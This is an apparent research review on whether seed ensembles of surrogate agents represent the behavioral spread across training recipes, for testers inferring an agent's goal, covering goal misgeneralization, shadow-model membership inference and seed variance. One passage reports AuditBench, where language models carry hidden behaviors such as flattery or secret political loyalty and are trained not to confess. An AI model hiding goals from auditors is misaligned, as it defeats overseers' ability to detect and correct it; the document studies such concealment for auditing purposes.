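# Whether seed ensembles capture the behavioral spread from architecture, hyperparameter and curriculum differences

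## Why testers train substitute agents and what their spread must represent

A seed ensemble is a set of machine-learning models trained with the same procedure, except for the random numbers that the training software draws. The differences between the models show how much their behavior depends on chance. Researchers mostly build seed ensembles to make predictions more accurate and to estimate their uncertainty. Another use, still largely a proposal, is to help identify the goal of an AI agent, a system that chooses actions in an environment. A tester would train substitute agents on each plausible goal and see which of them the agent resembles. To make this comparison, the tester must know how much substitutes with the same goal vary, and a seed ensemble is the easiest way to find out. But it may mislead, because the agent may differ from the substitutes in network design, settings, data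 and order of training.

### The test

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level full of enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. The agents earned the reward by touching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as skillfully as before. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

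Now suppose a tester receives such an agent (the agent under test) and knows little about how its developers trained it. Two goals fit its record, "get the coin" and "go right". The tester trains a batch of agents on each, and these are the surrogate agents. For the coin goal the training levels have to scatter the coin, or the surrogates may end up running right as well; Langosco and colleagues found that scattering it in just 2% of levels greatly improved matters. Surrogates and agent then all play levels where the two goals pull apart, and the tester asks which batch makes the agent's behavior more probable. In symbols,

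$$p(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\, p(R)$$

where $R$ is a candidate goal, written as a reward function, and $\tau$ is the agent's trajectory, the record of what it did. $p(R)$ is how plausible the tester found the goal beforehand, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is how probable that trajectory is for an agent with that goal. One can get $p(\tau \mid R)$ from a formula that makes high-reward trajectories exponentially more likely. Or one can train agents to maximize $R$ and look at what they do, which Langosco and colleagues mention as a possibility, adding in a footnote that it is intractable to compute in practice.

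Testers can get around this by reducing behavior to a single number. Privacy researchers have done so for years, with a test of almost the same design. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) introduced an attack that tests whether a certain record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains substitutes, called shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. Nobody can calculate the probability of a whole network under either hypothesis, so the attacker takes only each model's confidence $p$ in the right answer for that record, rescales it to $\log(p/(1-p))$, and fits a normal distribution to each half. The attacker then decides using the ratio of the two densities at the target model's value. The tester follows the same procedure, with a goal in place of the record and the share of trials in which an agent takes one of two paths in place of the confidence.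 Like the tester, the attacker doesn't know exactly how the target's owner trained it.

Watching the agent for longer cannot replace such a test. Work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior, has repeatedly shown that several rewards can explain the same actions, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the point to an agent's internal model of its world. The tester therefore needs situations in which the candidate goals call for different actions, and some idea of how much the behavior of agents with the same goal varies in those situations.

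### How one reward can yield different agents

Training determines a network's behavior only in situations like those it trained on. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) can score equally well in training and still produce different behavior in a new situation. They write that which one a developer gets depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others) and on random effects such as the weights' starting values. In CoinRun, both goals earn full reward on every training level, so the reward doesn't favor either one.

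The random effects come from the seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator. It determines the starting weights and often the order of the training examples or the levels an agent encounters. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 maze agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and then offered them a green line and a yellow gem. Many went to the line, while others went to the gem. Ordinary classifiers show similar variation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that models with the same ordinary test performance performed differently on stress tests, sometimes when they differed only in their seed. This held across image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record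 prediction.

Inductive biases come mostly from developers' deliberate choices. The architecture is what kinds of layers a network has, how many there are, and how they connect. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A curriculum is a planned order of tasks or data. These choices, the data, the objective and the length of training make up the training recipe, which is everything that defines a training run except the seed.

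Training recipes can affect an agent's goals as much as its skills. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on more than 100 different training sequences and found that a preference for features of the first goal could persist through a second stage of training on another goal. They trained one agent per sequence, with a single seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied the seed within a fixed recipe, so neither experiment can show whether seeds or recipes cause more variation.

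### Measuring how far two models differ

Comparing networks' weights is a poor way to compare their behavior. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights but not the network's outputs. Researchers therefore compare models in function space, the space of input-output behaviors, where two models are close if they give similar outputs for the same inputs.

The simplest measure there is the disagreement rate, the share of test inputs on which two models give different answers. For models $f_1$ and $f_2$ and test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

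$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_1(x_n) \neq f_2(x_n)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, used it on image classifiers, mostly small ones, and found that networks from different random starts disagreed far more than snapshots from a single training run did. The measure is still in use. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) applies it to a cheap kind of ensemble whose four members are small variations on one shared network, and reports almost no disagreement among them, where four separately trained networks disagreed substantially. The number of members in an ensemble is thus no guide to its variety.

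Bad models disagree more simply because they make more mistakes, and Fort and colleagues correct for that by dividing by the error rate:

$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{d}{1-a}$$

with $a$ the accuracy of the model under comparison. Say two models with 64% accuracy disagree on 25% of inputs, and two with 90% accuracy disagree on 8%. The weaker pair looks three times as diverse on the raw measure. After normalization it scores 0.69 against 0.80 for the stronger pair, and the order flips.

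Both measures need some care when applied to agents. An error rate requires a right answer, and there isn't one when an agent trained on yellow lines has to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, so only the raw rate applies. An agent may also act partly at random. Two copies of an agent that goes left half the time will differ on about half of all trials, so it is better to compare how often each agent makes each choice over many trials, as the calculations below do.

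### Two sources of spread

Let $B$ be some measured behavior, for instance the share of trials in which an agent takes the left path, and consider only agents with one particular goal. Each has a recipe $r$ and a seed. The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability theory, splits the variance of $B$ in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(B) = \operatorname{E}_r\big[\operatorname{Var}(B \mid r)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_r\big(\operatorname{E}[B \mid r]\big)$$

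The term $\operatorname{E}_r[\operatorname{Var}(B \mid r)]$ is the variance between seeds of one recipe, averaged over recipes. Its square root is the within-recipe spread. The term $\operatorname{Var}_r(\operatorname{E}[B \mid r])$ is the variance of the recipes' average behaviors, and its square root is the between-recipe spread.

A seed ensemble estimates $\operatorname{Var}(B \mid r)$ for the single recipe the tester happened to use. That is one ingredient of the within-recipe term, since another recipe may be more or less sensitive to its seed, and it contains no information at all about the between-recipe term. Going from ten seeds to a thousand pins down the same one number more exactly. (Estimating both terms takes runs from several recipes.)

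The size of the between-recipe term depends on what the tester knows, because the average over $r$ covers every recipe that the agent under test might have had. If the developers hand over their code, data and settings, only one recipe remains, so the between-recipe term is zero and a seed ensemble is the right tool. For an agent of unknown origin, many recipes are possible, and someone has to decide how wide a range to average over.

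Seed variance alone can mislead a tester. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to judge when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They used one reward for correct decisions and another that added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's own written reasoning. The resulting models scored 0.520 and 0.549 on a measure where 1 is perfect, a gap within the variation they saw when they repeated a single objective with new seeds. With one surrogate per goal, a tester could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the goal.

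### What the missing term does to a verdict

An invented example shows how much can hang on this. Agents can reach their destination by a left or a right path. Surrogates with goal A take the left path in 80% of trials on average and surrogates with goal B in 60%, and in both groups the standard deviation between seeds is 5 percentage points. The agent under test goes left in 66% of trials, over enough trials that sampling error hardly matters. If each group follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the natural logarithm of the odds that the evidence gives in favor of B is

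$$\ln(\text{odds}) = \frac{(80-60)\,(70-66)}{\sigma^2} = \frac{80}{\sigma^2}$$

where 70 is the midpoint between the two groups. With $\sigma = 5$ this comes to 80/25, or 3.2, and the odds are about 24 to 1. A tester who began undecided would now be 96% sure that the agent has goal B.

Suppose next that the agent's recipe is unknown, that 80% and 60% are averages over the possible recipes, and that the between-recipe standard deviation is 15 points. The variances add up to 25 + 225 = 250, and the logarithm of the odds drops to 0.32, which corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1. The same tester would be only 58% sure, because a recipe one standard deviation below average brings agents with goal A down to 65%, almost the same as the agent under test.

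Running more trials will not fix this, because they measure the agent's behavior more precisely without showing which way the agent's recipe pushed it. A test on which the goals lie further apart might help. If the agent kept the same relative position between the two groups, the gap would have to grow from 20 points to about 63 to restore odds of 24 to 1. The odds of 1.4 to 1 are approximate, since a normal curve centered on 80% with a standard deviation of nearly 16 points puts about a tenth of its area above 100%. The rescaling in the privacy attack is meant to avoid this kind of problem.

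### Accuracy on average and coverage

Researchers mostly measure whether an ensemble predicts well on average. Fort and colleagues, for example, judged theirs by accuracy and by the Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes. But a tester needs to know the ensemble's coverage, meaning how often the behavior of an agent left out of the ensemble falls inside the range the ensemble predicts.

An ensemble can get the average behavior right and still give a range that covers too few agents. In the invented example, a tester who relied on seeds alone would expect 95% of agents with goal A to go left in 70% to 90% of trials. The center of that range is exactly right, but when recipes vary as much as the example supposes, only about 46% of agents with goal A fall inside it.

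Something similar happened in privacy research, where wrong guesses about the target's training looked fairly harmless at first. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* reports that, with false alarms held to 0.1%, the attack on a ResNet-34 image classifier detected 5% of the training records using shadow models of the same design and 4% using ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 ones. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) finds that small mismatches in architecture weaken the attack only a little, though large ones could weaken it a good deal. But such figures show how well the attack separates members from non-members once the threshold is set correctly. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, object that earlier evaluations set it using the target's own labeled data, which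 a real attacker seldom has. When they set thresholds from shadow models alone, the false-alarm rates missed their intended values, and they cite earlier findings that even mild mismatches between shadow models and target can raise the false-alarm rate. A tester with one agent whose goal is unknown is in that attacker's position, with only surrogates to calibrate on.

Test results for current language models also depend on how the target was trained. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI investigator try to identify them. They trained some models on documents describing the behavior and others on conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. With its best tool, the investigator identified the behavior in 83% to 87% of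 runs on the document-trained models. On the demonstration-trained models, the same tool was only modestly better than plain chatting, and that advantage largely disappeared under the stricter training against confession. Testing the tool only on document-trained models would therefore have greatly overestimated how well it works on demonstration-trained ones.

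## What changes when only the random seed changes

A network retrained with a new seed usually gets almost the same score on an ordinary test. It may still answer a tenth of the questions differently, and it can behave very differently on inputs unlike its training data. A tester who relies on a seed ensemble needs to know which of these differences show up in it, and after how many runs. Most of the careful measurements date from 2019 to 2023 and come from image classifiers and small language models. Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely confirmed them.

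### Loss landscapes, modes and basins

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the right ones. Researchers picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. A training run begins at a random point and goes downhill in small steps until it reaches low ground. The bottom of the valley where it stops is called a mode, and the low region around it is called a basin.

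To find out whether two networks lie in the same basin, researchers blend their weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measure the barrier between two networks, which is the most by which the loss rises on the straight line from one to the other:

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

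Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the networks' weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\alpha$ sets the proportions of the blend. The two subtracted terms add up to the loss the blend would have if loss changed linearly from one network to the other. Networks with a barrier near zero count as sharing a basin.

Basins are only a rough guide to behavior, because two networks in different basins may differ only in the order of units within a layer, which doesn't affect their outputs. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested how much of the separation comes from such reordering. Blending the weights of five independently trained classifiers lowered accuracy by 72 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. After they reordered the units to match as well as their method allowed, blending lowered accuracy by 15 points. On a version of the data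 with 100 categories, reordering reduced the drop only from 68 points to 41, so much of the separation remained.

Low-loss paths can also connect networks that behave differently. Fort and colleagues traced curved paths between separately trained classifiers and found that predictions changed along these paths even though accuracy stayed nearly constant.

### New random starts compared with one solution

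Fort and colleagues wanted to explain why averaging the predictions of networks that differ only in their seed works so well. They suspected that each new start leads to a different mode, whereas methods that use less compute stay in the same one. To test this, they made variants of a trained classifier in four ways: shifting its weights in random directions, switching off random units, and drawing new weights from two versions of a normal distribution fitted to the last stretch of training. Some variants had weights quite far from the original's, but their predictions stayed close to the original's, as did those of snapshots taken during the run.

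New random starts produced clearly more varied predictions on photographs of house numbers, which the CIFAR-10 classifiers had never seen. Fort and colleagues measured how much the predicted probabilities differed using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.384 between independent runs, 0.153 between snapshots of one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the variants they tested. The advantage of new starts was larger for harder problems and more powerful networks. Even a sampling method designed to visit several modes within one run produced less variety than new starts did.

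The experiment compared different seeds with samples around one solution, so it doesn't show that seeds capture most of the variety there is. It used several network designs but always compared networks of the same design with each other, which leaves open whether a different recipe would have changed the answers more than a new seed did.

Their own analysis suggests that there was room for more. If two classifiers with accuracy $a$ made their mistakes independently on a problem with $C$ categories, they would disagree on a share

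$$2a(1-a)+(1-a)^2\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of the inputs. Fort and colleagues found that independently trained networks fell short of this level. For ten categories and 90% accuracy the formula gives 18.9%. Another team's classifiers with that accuracy disagreed on 10.7%, as the next experiment shows, because networks trained with the same recipe tend to stumble over the same pictures.

Lion and colleagues qualified the idea that variety requires different basins. They trained one network for a while, copied it, and finished training the copies with different data orders, so all the copies stayed in one basin. On the 100-category photos, five such copies together reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for five independent networks and 73.4% for a single one. They then trained the copies partly to imitate networks from other basins, and accuracy rose to 77.6% with the copies still in one basin.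 More of the gap to independent networks remained with vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier. A single basin can therefore hold most of the useful variety, but ordinary training did not find it. Lion and colleagues see no conflict with the earlier result, because they copied their network early in training, while Fort and colleagues sampled around a finished solution.

### A single bit is enough

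A seed usually controls several sources of randomness at once. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) separated them by training a 14-layer CIFAR-10 image classifier 100 times for each source, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The sources were the starting weights, the order of the images, the random cropping and flipping of images during training, and tiny inconsistencies in cuDNN, a library of low-level routines for graphics processors. They then repeated the experiment with a much smaller disturbance, changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows.

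| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Cropping and flipping | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN inconsistencies | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The four sources of variation clearly don't contribute independently. If they did, their variances would sum, and the standard deviation with all four varying would be about 0.47 points instead of 0.26.

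Summers and Dinneen attribute this to the instability of training. In one pair of runs whose initial weights differed by a single bit, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (a full pass through the training data), 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. Both runs ended at about 90%. Because training magnifies even tiny differences in the weights, any source of noise that changes them produces the full spread, and adding a second source does not increase it.

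Surrogates that differ only in their starting weights will vary about as much as surrogates that also differ in data order and every other random detail, so a tester can't make a seed ensemble more representative by randomizing more of the training process. Getting a wider spread requires changing the architecture, hyperparameters or curriculum.

The pattern held for other image classifiers, for the much larger ImageNet collection of photos (20.6% disagreement from a one-bit change, 20.7% from full randomness) and for a small language model. It did not hold for linear models, which have no hidden layers and ended up with the same answers after a one-bit change. It also did not hold on handwritten digits, where a one-bit change caused 0.30% disagreement and full randomness caused 0.56%.

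The length of training also matters. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated the experiment by multiplying one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, pairs of networks disagreed on 5.14% of images, nearly the same as the 5.19% for entirely different seeds. In short runs, the small change caused disagreement on 7.0% to 7.5% of images and new seeds on about 8.5%, so varying everything does help when networks are undertrained. This may partly explain why earlier studies disagree about which source of randomness matters most. Fort and colleagues, for example, found that starting weights had more influence than data order.

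Much of a run's course depends on early training. Kwok and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same randomness and perturbed one network in each pair at a chosen point. Near the start, changing a single weight reliably sent the two networks into different basins. This effect faded quickly as training went on, although larger perturbations could still separate networks that small ones could not. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also describes an early chaotic phase followed by a stable one. Summers and Dinneen saw a more gradual decline. When they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 epochs, accuracy still varied nearly as much as with randomness from the start. But they left the randomness on until the end, whereas Kwok and colleagues perturbed each pair only once.

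Developers often fine-tune a pretrained network, which means training it further on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights, though the degree varied greatly between tasks and longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Surrogates fine-tuned from one pretrained model may therefore resemble each other more than surrogates trained from scratch, and a tester who saves money by fine-tuning could underestimate even the within-recipe spread.

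### Luck on ordinary inputs

Two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree on a tenth of all images. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves to check whether networks that did better on one half also did better on the other. The networks in the top quarter on one half were on average only 0.02 points better than the rest on the other half.

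Each network's mistakes were nearly independent from one photo to another. In one example, 36.2% of the networks recognized a certain photo and 60.7% recognized another. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of the networks would recognize both, and 21.83% did.

Such coin flips make the variance between seeds look larger than it is, because a finite test set happens to favor some networks. Jordan corrects for this with the estimate

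$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(e)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}(e_i)\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of test images, $e$ is a network's error rate on all of them, and $e_i$ is 1 if the network gets image $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. Both variances are taken over seeds. The sum is the variance that independent coin flips would produce, so whatever remains reflects real differences between the networks. For the 64-epoch runs, the remaining standard deviation was 0.033 points.

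The proof doesn't require $e_i$ to be an error. In a test of goals, it could record whether a surrogate took the left path in level $i$. The formula would measure how much surrogates differ in their general tendency to go left, apart from chance variation on particular levels. Without this correction, a tester may mistake noise from a short test for differences between seeds.

Jordan also gives a short proof of an earlier result that explains the size of the disagreement. Suppose the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that when 30% of them call a picture a cat, it really is a cat 30% of the time. Two of them will then disagree about as often as one of them is wrong. The classifiers that Summers and Dinneen used fit this well, with an error rate of 10.0% and a disagreement rate of 10.7%. The result probably also explains why disagreement varied so much between their architectures,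 from about 20% for a 6-layer network to under 5% for an 18-layer one. On ordinary inputs, the disagreement rate is therefore largely another measure of how often models make mistakes, and we can infer little from it about what they would do where two goals would lead to different behavior.

Jordan found two situations in which seeds produce real differences in quality. One was fine-tuning BERT-Large, the bigger version of a language model Google released in 2018. Its corrected standard deviation was 2.08 points, about ten times that of BERT-Base.

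The spread between seeds was also larger on unfamiliar data. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photos, the corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photos and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. With the larger spread, roughly every 50 runs will include two that differ by more than a point on sketches. A run's scores on different unfamiliar collections were at most weakly correlated, except between two collections that both contain many sketch-like images. A tester therefore can't assume that the spread between seeds on one unusual test applies to another.

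### Same test score, different rule

The differences between seeds on sketches were small in absolute terms. Differences between seeds can be enormous when two rules fit the training data but give different answers on the test, as can happen for an agent with an ambiguous goal.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They all got the same 66% of the examples right and the same 5% wrong.

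In many training examples, a model can get the right answer by saying "yes" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. The researchers therefore also tested the models on sentences where this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor," but a model that ignores word order will say it does. Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. A normal distribution with those values would put 95% of models between −14% and 52%, a range that includes impossible scores and excludes the best models.

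The effect of the seed varied across test categories. On trick questions with passive sentences, every model scored between 0% and 4%, and in several easy categories all 100 models had perfect or nearly perfect scores. The spread across seeds depends on both the training recipe and the test, so an ensemble whose members agree on one test may disagree on another that looks similar.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many equally good solutions that the training data leave open, and they expected even more variation if BERT's pretraining were repeated too. They also cite an earlier experiment that trained six types of network 100 times each on artificial data that fit two rules. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while others learned one rule in some runs and the other rule in the rest. So the spread across seeds can depend heavily on the recipe.

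*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) connected these behaviors to the loss landscape by measuring loss barriers between the same 100 models on ordinary test sentences. The models fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high ones between them. Models in the larger cluster tended to take account of sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. A similar division appeared among models trained to recognize duplicate questions. This was unexpected because image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model had generally ended up in a single basin.

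Longer training would probably not have brought the clusters together. Juneja and colleagues tracked models as they learned to identify duplicate questions. Some models near the edge of the shortcut cluster moved toward the other cluster, while those near its center became more firmly part of it. The division isn't perfectly sharp, since models near the edge behaved a little like those just across it. The clusters also differed somewhat in their ordinary test scores.

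Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the split inside the networks by joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. They used the ten best and ten worst models on the shortcut test. Joins in the first three quarters of the network did little harm. Higher up, joining a model that used the shortcut to one that did not markedly reduced accuracy, while joining two models of the same kind still worked. The models apparently learned similar features and diverged only in how the last layers used them.

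More recent studies report equally large effects. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), neither data order nor starting weights affected accuracy on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, changing either one often shifted accuracy by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. Data order and starting weights had about equal influence, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

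*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often software can prove that no small change to an input would alter a network's answer. Across just ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. By comparison, ordinary ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5 across 50 seeds in an earlier study the paper cites. On one dataset, the networks' results on two sets of test inputs had a correlation of 96.3%, so the differences between networks there were clearly more than luck in the choice of inputs. On another dataset, the correlation was only 45.5%.

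### Which object a maze agent prefers

Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran the experiment that comes closest to testing goals. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, and the agents then split between pursuing a green line and a yellow gem. Using small mazes without dead ends shortened a training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, which let them train over 1,000 agents. The seed set both the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on, so agents with different seeds also trained on somewhat different data.

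The researchers measured skill separately from preference. A competent agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Agents on their way to one object accidentally stepped on another about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing something in 80% of trials as a full preference for it.

The 100 agents were deeply divided between the green line and the gem, though they mostly kept their skill. When the line was red instead, the same agents looked fairly uniform. Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference.

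The agents that went to the green line may have been responding to its color rather than its shape. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking at either grid, and nothing in training favors one over the other. The researchers hypothesize that agents relying on the green grid later went for the green line, and agents relying on the red grid went for the yellow gem. They then trained 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, where the agents' choices between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between a red line and a yellow gem. A tester who considered only "lines" and "yellow things" as possible goals would have put many of these agents in the wrong group.

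The hypothesis doesn't explain every result. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background could find it in only one grid, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. They also caution that their simple mazes may not have been varied enough for agents to learn anything that carries over to richer settings.

Some behaviors were very rare. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. The researchers list nine such oddities, excluding one they attribute to chance. They were looking for outliers among 22 measurements per agent, so it isn't surprising that they found some. But each agent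 played 1,000 levels per test, so a strong preference is not measurement noise.

### What five or ten seeds can miss

A seed ensemble is a random sample of the models that one recipe can produce. If a fraction $p$ of those models show a behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ runs is $1-(1-p)^k$.

| How common the behavior is | 5 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
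| 1 run in 10 | 41% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 run in 50 | 10% | 18% | 87% | over 99% |
| 1 run in 500 | 1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

Ten runs will almost always reveal an even split, like the one between agents that preferred red and green lines, but they will miss a behavior as rare as Agent-439's 98% of the time. A tester who sees no sign of a behavior in ten runs can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than 26% of all runs.

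Behaviors that are each rare can be fairly common as a group. If nine agents in 512 are odd in some way, an ensemble of ten has about a 16% chance of including at least one. The agent under test also has almost a 2% chance of being odd, even if its developers used exactly the tester's recipe. A tester who fits a normal curve to ten typical surrogates would assign an odd agent's behavior a probability near zero and might conclude that the agent must have a different goal.

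Estimating how rare such behaviors are takes more runs than most testers could carry out. If a behavior appears once in 512 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency extends from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. A tester would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-500 behavior at least once. For one recipe and one candidate goal, those runs would take 1,000 hours on a graphics processor in the simplified mazes and 60,000 hours in the original ones.

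## How hyperparameters and architectures widen the spread

To learn how agents from other training recipes behave, a tester has to change the recipe, and the easiest parts to change are the hyperparameters and the architecture. Between 2020 and 2023, several teams measured how much variety these changes add beyond that from seeds. They all studied image classifiers, and most wanted more accurate ensembles, which influenced the networks they chose. On ordinary photos, new hyperparameters added a little disagreement and new architectures added somewhat more. The differences were far larger on photos unlike the training data.

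### A grid of seeds and settings

Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a grid of trained networks. Networks in the same column share hyperparameters but have different random starts, which usually lead them to different modes. Networks in the same row share a random start but have different hyperparameters. A seed ensemble comes from one column and a hyperparameter ensemble from one row.

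The researchers wanted to pick members from anywhere in the grid without having to train every network in it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train many networks, each with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
2. Build a first ensemble from them. Begin with the network that does best on validation data (examples held back from training), then keep adding whichever network most improves the ensemble's combined score. Stop when the ensemble has enough different members or when no addition helps.
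3. Take the settings of the chosen networks and train each of them again with several new seeds.
4. Repeat the selection on this larger collection.

In the larger experiments, the first step took 100 runs. For an ensemble of four, the third step adds at most 16 more, whereas training all 100 settings with four seeds each would take 400. If varying the settings brings no benefit, the procedure can return an ordinary seed ensemble.

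Wenzel and colleagues compared the result with a seed ensemble that used the best settings from the same search. The table gives the normalized disagreement in each case. ResNet-20 is a 20-layer image classifier, LeNet is a much older and smaller design, and Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothes.

| Network and data | Members | New seeds only | New seeds and settings | Increase |
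|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1.393 | 1.451 | 4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 1.177 | 1.323 | 12% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.695 | 0.896 | 29% |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.479 | 0.656 | 37% |

The increases for ResNet-20 are modest, and they come from varying only a few hyperparameters. Wenzel and colleagues varied six strengths of regularization (here a penalty on large weights), one for each block of the network, and label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident. They kept the learning rate, the length of training and the data the same, though a developer's recipe could differ from the tester's in any of these.

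The LeNet experiments searched much wider ranges, with dropout, which switches off random units during training, going from 0.1% to 90% and weight penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. This may be one reason for the larger increases, although the networks were also smaller and the figures noisier, with standard errors of up to about 0.11. In most of the small-network experiments, going from three members to five hardly changed disagreement when only the seed varied, but usually raised it more when settings varied too. On Fashion-MNIST, for instance, disagreement in LeNet ensembles rose from 0.475 to 0.479 with new seeds alone and from 0.594 to 0.656 with new seeds and settings.

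Even the modest ResNet-20 figures may overstate the effect. Wenzel and colleagues describe the divisor as one minus the accuracy. If that means the whole ensemble's accuracy, varying the settings shrank the divisor by making the ensemble more accurate. Undoing the division would give a raw disagreement rate of about 8.7% on CIFAR-10 with or without varied settings, and a rise from 32% to 34% on CIFAR-100.

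The researchers also tested a pure row of the grid on the small networks, and it tended to beat a pure column. This may not mean that hyperparameters are a richer source of variety than seeds, because the selection step had picked the row from 50 candidates to work well together, while the column was one good setting trained several times.

### Each architecture in its own region

Changing the architecture can shift a network's predictions further. In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) drew five architectures at random from a large family of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Architectures in this family use the same kinds of operations but connect them differently. The researchers trained each architecture on CIFAR-10 with 20 seeds and compared the predictions of all 100 networks on the test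 images. They used t-SNE, which draws a flat map with similar items close together. The networks formed a separate cluster for each architecture.

A seed ensemble of one design would therefore have stayed within one cluster, however many members it had. A tester can't judge from the map how much that matters, because t-SNE shows neighbors well but distances unreliably. The gaps between clusters may be large or small compared with the clusters themselves.

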